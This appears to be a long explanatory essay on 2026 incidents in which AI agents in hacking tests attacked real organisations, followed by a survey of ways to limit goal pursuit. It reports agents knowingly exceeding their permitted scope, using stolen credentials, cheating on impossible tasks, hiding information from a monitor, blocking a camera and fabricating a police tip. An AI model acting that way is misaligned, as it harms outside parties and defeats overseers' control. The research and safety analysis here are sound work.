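The agents often wrote that they were exceeding their permitted limits. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike the older models in the planning tests, which almost never recognised an impossible task, these agents recognised that theirs was impossible, and many treated that as a reason to cheat.

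Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

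Some agents also gave up their own chances of passing to get information for the others. Those that had already seen a calculated flag believed the scorer would disqualify them, so they had less to lose. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated before ending its run for an experiment, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Unlike the selling program, these agents chose methods that nobody had given them and switched when a more promising one appeared. The harm occurred because the tasks were impossible, the isolation didn't work, and the agents gave a passing score more weight than the limits they had recognised. Fixing any one of these faults would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI had also had a warning, since agents had used another unsanctioned message board in June and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some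 tests, replaced the affected system and restarted on 7 July, but a new board appeared the next day.

#### Limits of the inquiry

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. They estimate that they eventually had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI. They gave about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, to analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

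OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. It limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many others are paraphrased, and it removed some details of how the main research model was trained and used. The investigators say the report omits nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They accepted no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free computing. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

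The general course of events is well supported, because the messages and transcripts agree and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The counts of motives are much less certain. The inquiry didn't examine how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse.

The records of one incident also aren't enough to determine how much the agents influenced one another. The agent that wrote "peers doing it" might have carried on even if its peers had not. One researcher noted that the agents' training had in some cases included collaborating with other agents, which might explain why they followed requests on the message board, but this was outside the inquiry's scope.

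### Anthropic's accounts of its own incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It describes four incidents that occurred during hacking exercises. Each exercise had a fictional scenario and a flag to retrieve. The prompts said that the models had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models did have internet access, because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

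| Model | Its task | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Hack a fictional company | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one victim's credentials to enter a database | Ran out of time while preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Attack a target that the test later switched off | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems nearby and downloaded files | Recognised a real company and stopped |
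| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat app | Attacked a real company with almost the same name, copied user data and deleted an account | Lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attack a target that it accidentally made unreachable | Broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information | Used up its budget |

In July, Anthropic first described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew this view in its September assessment. There it blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a readiness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5 and least concerned about the early Opus 4.6, which tried to abandon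 its task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work.

There is good evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased during the incident. Anthropic showed each result from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about the results of only 1% of its actions.

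Anthropic also restarted the models from points in their records after changing the text they saw. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of copies that mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using its original route only when the text said outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then 22% of copies looked for a simulated way to publish.

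Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Further evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model acted against the target in about 67% of restarts with that evidence, compared with 69% of unmodified restarts. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and in those restarts the model mostly read pages and data. A direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. A clear list of permitted targets would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but Mythos 5's response to reminders suggests that it might have ignored such a list.

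Anthropic judged the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. In each one, it found a single model pursuing its assigned task, with no attempt to coordinate, hide evidence or pursue other goals. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude models had:

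- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- got round limits on their tool for fetching web pages

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police form to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. On a page about the murder, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and the department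 called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic judged these actions much less severe than the earlier incidents and said they had minimal real-world impact. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The false tip can be explained without recklessness or a long plan. The model was asked to try out web pages, and a form is an obvious thing to try, though the model still should not have invented a witness.

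### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Many people call agents like these "rogue". One objection is that the word suggests a machine that has escaped to pursue its own aims, when these agents were software given badly specified tasks in badly contained environments. OpenAI's agents were pursuing the passing score they had been told to get. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their exercises, and the early Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up. Calling them rogue may also distract from the people who set impossible tasks, left connections open and restarted a test three days after an outage.

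This explanation is largely right about the agents' aims, but it leaves out too much of what went wrong. ExploitGym's instructions specified what counted, and the agents discussed that limit at length before trying to get round it. The selling program in 2010 was also badly specified, but it never recognised a limit and then justified exceeding it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models in the same environment, a hacking challenge in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. UK AISI reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs, or 21%. That leaves one affected run among the 79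 with other models, or about 1%. Poor containment alone would not easily explain such a large difference between models.

The Record quotes the institute as saying that its own design choices enabled the incident "to some degree", but that the activity showed signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors". The agents can fairly be described as pursuing assigned goals by means they had reason to know were forbidden or harmful. "Rogue" is acceptable shorthand for those means, but it misleadingly suggests that the agents chose their own goals.

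### Weighing means and ends, or trained persistence

An agent may break into a company's systems because it has compared its options and expects the attack to help it reach its goal. Another may do so because training rewarded it for never giving up, so it tries one thing after another. The damage is the same, but the first agent should stop once the attack is no longer useful, while the second may continue.

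The records from OpenAI contain signs that agents weighed their options. One agent that was about to submit its task considered a risky trick that would also give the other agents information about the scorer. It estimated that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its own result in more than 20%, so it dropped the idea. Agents looking for volunteers for dangerous experiments chose agents with little budget left. The leading coordinator turned away from Hugging Face when it searched there and found no link to the targets.

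There are also signs of persistence. Many agents joined the attack without much deliberation and with only a vague idea of how it would help. Anthropic found what it calls a momentum effect in Mythos 5 by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model's turns between the reminder and the harmful step | Copies that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
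| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

The reminder was still true three turns later, so a consistent planner should have given it the same weight. The model seems to have continued because of its own recent activity.

Mythos 5 carried on when the evidence that the system was real became stronger. This could be habit, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. It could also be planning with an objective that gives almost no weight to harming outsiders, as when the hospital robot used the emergency passage until someone added a penalty. Either kind of agent could ignore new evidence of harm, so telling them apart requires testing whether the agent responds to evidence that the action no longer helps its own task.

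Anthropic came close to testing this with the internal research model. It told the model that if a fault had made the task impossible, it could end the task without penalty by giving a reason. When it was restarted at the point where it discovered its target was gone, the model quit within four turns every time. When it was restarted later, while it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The first result suggests that the model continued partly because it saw no acceptable way to stop, and the second suggests that stopping gets harder once a search is under way. However, the new instruction changed two things at once by removing the penalty for quitting and also suggesting it.

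A better comparison would apply outcome devaluation, the test psychologists used on rats. Researchers would restart many copies of one agent from the moment before it joined an attack, with identical permissions and risks. Half the copies would learn from a reliable source that the outside company has nothing that could affect their score. A second comparison would keep the attack useful but vary how much of the agent's own earlier hacking appears in its record.

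| Change | Agent that weighs means and ends | Agent with trained persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The attack can no longer help its task | Doesn't join | Joins about as often as before |
| The attack still helps, but the record of earlier hacking is much shorter | Joins about as often as before | Joins less often |

*Instrumental Choices* ran something like the first comparison by making a permitted shortcut useless, and agents almost stopped using it. But its tasks were short, so persistence had little time to build up. Running the comparison on successive training checkpoints would also show whether reinforcement learning on long tasks strengthens the second pattern.

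OpenAI's main research model would be the natural model to test, but the investigators couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Researchers could start with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack and is publicly available. The most likely result is a mixture, as in the two-step task, where people combined planning with habit.

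## Limiting how far an agent pursues its goal

The hospital robot rarely needs the best route to ward 4. The tenth-best would usually get the medicine there in time, and its high score is less likely to be the result of an error. Researchers have therefore proposed several ways to limit how far an agent pursues its goal. Some change how the agent chooses among strategies or how it scores them. Others change how far ahead it learns to look during training, or what it may do without asking.

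### Stopping at good enough

**Satisficing**, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for an outcome that meets a set standard rather than the best possible one. The standard has to be realistic. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that an agent whose standard is too high keeps exploring and never settles.

Suppose the robot accepts any route that scores at least 80. Of the three routes scored earlier, the main corridor fails with 72, while the lift (83) and the emergency passage (93) pass. A maximiser would always take the passage, whereas the satisficer takes the first acceptable route it finds, which may still be the passage.

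Stuart Armstrong raised a more serious objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). If an agent can rewrite its own program, turning itself into a maximiser may be an easy way to meet its standard. In a reader's example, Sally, a satisficer on a game show, wants an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

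One reply is to put the limit inside the utility function, so that any number of paperclips above 9 counts as 9. Sally then gains nothing by holding out for more. The cap also removes the incentive to take some absurd gambles. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, which would satisfy the original Sally, but with the cap it is worth almost nothing. However, an agent with a capped utility is still a maximiser, and it may spend a lot of effort making sure that it has 9 paperclips.

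*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives a planner a target range instead. The planner looks for policies whose expected totals fall inside the range, then uses safety and performance criteria to choose among them. A hospital could ask for 20 to 25 deliveries a day and have the robot prefer the plan that disturbs the fewest people. The criteria determine which acceptable plan is chosen, but the designer still has to think of the right ones.

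### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the **quantilizer** as a way to limit harms that nobody has listed in advance (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the routes that hospital porters take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. At *q* = 1 it imitates the porters, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to routes that porters sometimes take.

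The limit on harm follows from how the probabilities change. Let D(a) be the probability of action *a* in ordinary behaviour, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. An action below the cut-off has Q(a) = 0. The actions above it have a total probability of *q* in ordinary behaviour, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If action *a* does harm h(a), which is never negative, then

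expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ [D(a) / q] h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

For q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary level. Suppose porters use 1,000 routes equally often, and only one does harm, 1,000 points per trip, which the robot's objective does not measure. The porters then cause an average of 1 point of harm per trip. If the harmful route also has the highest score, a maximiser takes it every time and causes 1,000 points per trip. The quantilizer picks at random from the best 100 routes, so it takes the harmful one on average once in 100 trips and causes an average of 10 points per trip.

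The designer doesn't need to know which route is harmful, but does need to choose *q*. If the scores of ordinary routes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, the trade-off looks like this:

| q | Average score | Most harm expected | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 1 | 69.0 |
| 0.5 | 78.0 | 2 | 76.0 |
| 0.2 | 84.0 | 5 | 79.0 |
| 0.1 | 87.5 | 10 | 77.5 |
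| 0.01 | 96.7 | 100 | −3.3 |

A *q* of about 0.2 gives the best guarantee. If the porters did a tenth as much harm, the best *q* would be about 0.03. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that it is unclear how to estimate the ordinary level of harm or decide what risk is acceptable.

The bound also assumes that the effects missing from the objective can only be harmful. For example, porters may stop to help lost visitors, which the robot's objective doesn't count. The fastest tenth of trips would include few such stops, so the quantilizer would lose most of this benefit. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the missing effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

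Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise those points leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball game, an agent could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people doing the tasks. They beat the maximisers on all three tasks, but beat plain imitation only at hopping and did somewhat worse than it on the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is therefore too generous. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

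Long tasks are also difficult, because if a robot quantilizes each move separately with q = 0.1, a particular harmful sequence of six moves can become 10⁶ times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. If the robot instead ranks whole plans and quantilizes once, the sequence can become at most ten times as likely. However, the robot then selects much less strongly than it would by choosing well at every move. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this approach for whole policies and gives an efficient algorithm for environments with finitely many states.

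Quantilizers are less vulnerable than satisficers to Armstrong's objection. If one ordinary action in a million would create a maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes such an action at most once in 100,000 choices.

A related idea is to choose at random but give higher-scoring options better odds. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tried this on a simulated robot arm. A neural network proposed up to 75 short movements, a simulator predicted and scored each one, and the robot carried out the best. Across 60 tasks, going from 1 proposal to 75 cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5% when the simulator was accurate, but only to 9.1% when it had errors. On some tasks, more proposals led to more violations. In one that involved moving a banana, violations rose from 40% of runs with 5 proposals to 80% with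 50, although Khattar and colleagues chose this task to show the effect and ran it only ten times at each setting.

With 75 proposals and a simulated arm that responded too weakly, choosing at random in this way reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, violations fell only from 9.8% to 8.2%. The method helps modestly, but it needs tuning because no single amount of randomness was best for every kind of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers an answer's score when that score is uncertain, much like the correction for the optimizer's curse.

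### Penalties for side effects

The 30-point penalty for using the emergency passage worked because someone had thought of the passage. A general **side-effect penalty** discourages unnecessary changes that nobody listed. The agent maximises

task score − λ × (change compared with doing nothing)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hard part is measuring change, since counting every difference would penalise the robot for warming the air in a corridor. In 2019 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed measuring how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve other goals. They called this attainable utility preservation.

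Suppose the quickest route scores 95 but involves shoving a linen trolley down the stairs, and the best alternative scores 90. Before the shove, the robot could earn 10 points by fetching the linen, but afterwards it can earn none. At λ = 1, the quickest route's score falls to 85, so the robot takes the alternative. At λ = 0.2, it falls only to 93, so the robot still shoves the trolley. If λ is very large, the robot may not move at all, because almost anything it does changes some ability a little.

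In small grid worlds, this method avoided several kinds of side effect even when the researchers generated the other goals at random. A 2020 follow-up had similar success in SafeLife, a more complex simulated environment. But some tasks, such as curing a patient, require large changes, and a penalty that doesn't exempt these changes will discourage them along with the harmful ones.

A penalty also depends on the agent's predictions. In the robot-arm study, the score gave safety and progress equal weight. Sometimes the simulator predicted a violation, but progress outweighed the penalty. At other times it predicted no violation and was wrong. Considering only movements that the simulator predicts to be safe solves the first problem but not the second. When Khattar and colleagues applied that rule to one set of saved decisions, the number of decisions that led to an unpredicted violation rose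 from 95 with 5 proposed movements to 161 with 75 proposed movements. Searching more movements turned up more that looked safe because of errors in the simulator.

### The off-switch game

An agent with a side-effect penalty still treats its objective as settled. An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision gives it information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized this idea in *The Off-Switch Game*.

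A robot has a plan and can carry it out immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it continue or switches it off. The robot's objective is to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what the plan is worth. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10:

- Act immediately: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
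- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person blocks the plan only if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. This gives the robot a reason to leave the off switch working, contrary to what instrumental convergence would suggest. The robot has this reason only if it treats the person's choice as evidence about the plan, rather than as a random event like a power cut.

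The result can fail if people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, and the robot's confidence that the plan is good is *p*, which is at least one half. Waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, and acting immediately is worth 20*p* − 10. Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the probability the robot assigns to the plan being bad.

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting, person never errs | Waiting is better if the error rate is below |
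|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But an overconfident robot would reason the same way about a competent adult.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the paper also studies a person whose errors become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

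Δ = σ² S − |μ| C

Here S is how strongly, on average, the person's choice responds to the plan's value, and C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes these assumptions as typically unrealistic, and so solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), uncertainty is again necessary for the robot to keep its switch when the person is imperfectly rational.

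Too much doubt about people's preferences makes a robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. If the robot has other ways to learn what people want, it could disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself. Once it has learned enough to no longer be in doubt, it has no reason to wait for people to decide.

The largest gap is that the robot in the game already has the person's utility as its objective. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a passing score, so doubt about what people wanted wouldn't necessarily have given them a reason to stop. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests ranking objectives in layers. An agent whose first layer is to respect a person's decision about shutdown would compare the usefulness of two options only if both respected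 that decision equally, so even a delivery worth 1,000 points couldn't outweigh the decision. Developers would still have to train an agent that really has those priorities.

### Rewarding each step by approval

Reinforcement learning carries a late reward back to the early steps that led to it, as the Q-learning update did for the delivery. It does the same for an early step that makes cheating possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this link. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to maximise only

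reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. It must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

A robot might cover a corridor camera so that, five moves later, it can take a forbidden shortcut unseen. Ordinary reinforcement learning would strengthen this behavior because the shortcut makes the trip shorter. Under MONA, the robot earns a reward for covering the camera only if the overseer approves of that step, and the overseer presumably wouldn't, even without suspecting the shortcut. The robot can still learn long plans if each step makes sense to the overseer.

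Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- **Programming.** Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a task and then a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loans.** The same model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. In this invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances critically. MONA's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
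- **Boxes.** An agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the box go in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could push in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

In the loan task, the cheating came back when the approval depended on results. The researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval, instead of asking an overseer for a forecast. The agent then learned to pass nationality to that copy through the tone of the summary.

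MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing the expected answers into a program. Farquhar and colleagues reply that overseers can usually detect this more easily than multi-step cheating, and that developers should keep steps short enough to evaluate.

MONA reduces performance because an overseer can't approve a brilliant move without seeing why it is good. The paper's example is "Move 37", played in 2016 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The move baffled top players but turned out to be excellent. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Allowing the agent to optimise over a few more steps recovers some performance but also makes cheating more likely.

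Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, partly because those systems could do only limited harm. The 2026 incidents weaken that reason, but it isn't clear that MONA would have prevented them. All three MONA experiments were small, and the two with language models had only two steps each.

### Approving plans and renewing permission

A hospital can also leave the robot's planning unchanged and require a person to approve each plan before the robot carries it out. This works only if the robot follows the approved plan. Oota and colleagues found that language-model agents often abandoned a plan that was only in their prompt, so ordinary software should enforce the approved steps.

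It also works only if people notice bad plans, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do when the plans are long. In 2025 Gaole He and colleagues studied 248 people using a language-model assistant for everyday tasks such as booking flights. The assistant wrote a plan first, and people could take part in both planning and execution. Involving people could help, but they also trusted plausible-looking plans that didn't deserve it. These plans were far shorter than those of an agent that works for days.

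In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught about a third of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People who have approved many of an agent's good plans in a row may likewise stop checking carefully.

Longer plans are also more likely to be held up by false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of harmless steps, a ten-step plan has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and a fifty-step plan has a 64% chance. The reviewer can either hold up most long plans or become more lenient, which lets more harmful steps through. Reviewing only the steps that are hard to undo would reduce this problem, if someone can identify them.

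Approval given at the start can't cover a plan the agent makes later. OpenAI's agents had permission to attack a test program, but they came up with the idea of breaking into Hugging Face days later. In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) proposes fresh authorisation whenever a task changes materially. The system around the agent decides whether the new action is permitted, because an agent intent on finishing may decide in its own favour. The hospital robot might not need approval to take a new route to ward 4, but it would need approval to borrow a nurse's key card.

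An agent can also lose track of its permissions. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an OpenAI report from October about an agent whose context was cleared mid-task. The agent then "pursued an unrelated malicious email task" and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message, though it never ran them. Zava recommends that the software reload the task and its limits before the agent can use a tool again.

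Companies are starting to sell such controls. *1Password limits AI agent access with task-based verification* (Anthony, 2026) describes a product that grants access for particular tasks and keeps passwords outside the model. Shared standards are less advanced. OAuth is a widely used system for letting one service act on a user's behalf. According to *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026), the group responsible for OAuth spent part of autumn 2026 discussing whether its assumptions still suit software agents. The proposals it discussed are not yet standards.

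Software can easily block a new web address or password, but detecting that an agent's task has changed is much harder when the agent keeps using the tools it already has.

### Whether to build autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that some agents need more than better limits. They worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls:

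| What the model controls | Who is in control |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the program runs | People |
| Which of several set paths the program takes | Mostly people |
| Which tool to use, and with what inputs | People and the system |
| Which steps to take, and when to stop | Mostly the system |
| Writing and running new code | The system |

They argue that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people hand over control, because small errors combine over many steps and the agent can act outside the limits people foresaw. They find no clear benefit in the top level of autonomy that would justify these risks. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People caught the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

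That is a strong case for human judgement before an irreversible decision, but a weaker one for human control over every kind of task. In their own review, Mitchell and colleagues find that some benefits, such as help with complicated work, also grow with autonomy. Their definition of a fully autonomous agent is also unclear, because the text requires that it can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", while the table puts any system that writes and runs new code at the top level. The table would include most coding agents of 2026, even one confined to a sealed test environment. The definition in the text is better because it is based on the missing limits, which are the problem.

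Bounded autonomy lets an agent act without approval within set limits. Requiring approval for every action would make the agent much less useful. A nurse who had to approve every turn the hospital robot made would save little effort over carrying the medicine. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a data centre and can choose any settings within a safe range, but none outside it. They add that this works best where people understand the environment and know which actions are dangerous. Bounded autonomy should therefore suit a robot in a hospital corridor better than an agent on the open internet.

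*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that advanced AI systems don't have to behave as if they maximised a single utility function in every situation. Developers could build tools that pursue goals consistently only within a limited task. A robot whose objective covers one delivery would have little reason to stop someone from switching it off afterwards, although it might still resist during the delivery.

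Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative in 2025, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would answer questions by weighting those theories by their probability. In Bellot and colleagues' medical example, treatment 1 had an 80% chance of success for patients on the second drug under one world model and a 40% chance under the other. A Scientist AI that considered both models equally likely would answer 60%, and it could also report the disagreement, leaving a doctor to decide what to do.

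Someone could still build a goal-driven agent from such a system by putting it in a loop, even though the system itself has no goal. A program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to get the medicine to ward 4 and carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the same predictions to limit an agent. The system would estimate the chance that the agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the chance is too high. This would allow some autonomy, but the limit would be only as good as the predictions, and the agent's search might find actions whose danger the Scientist AI underestimates.
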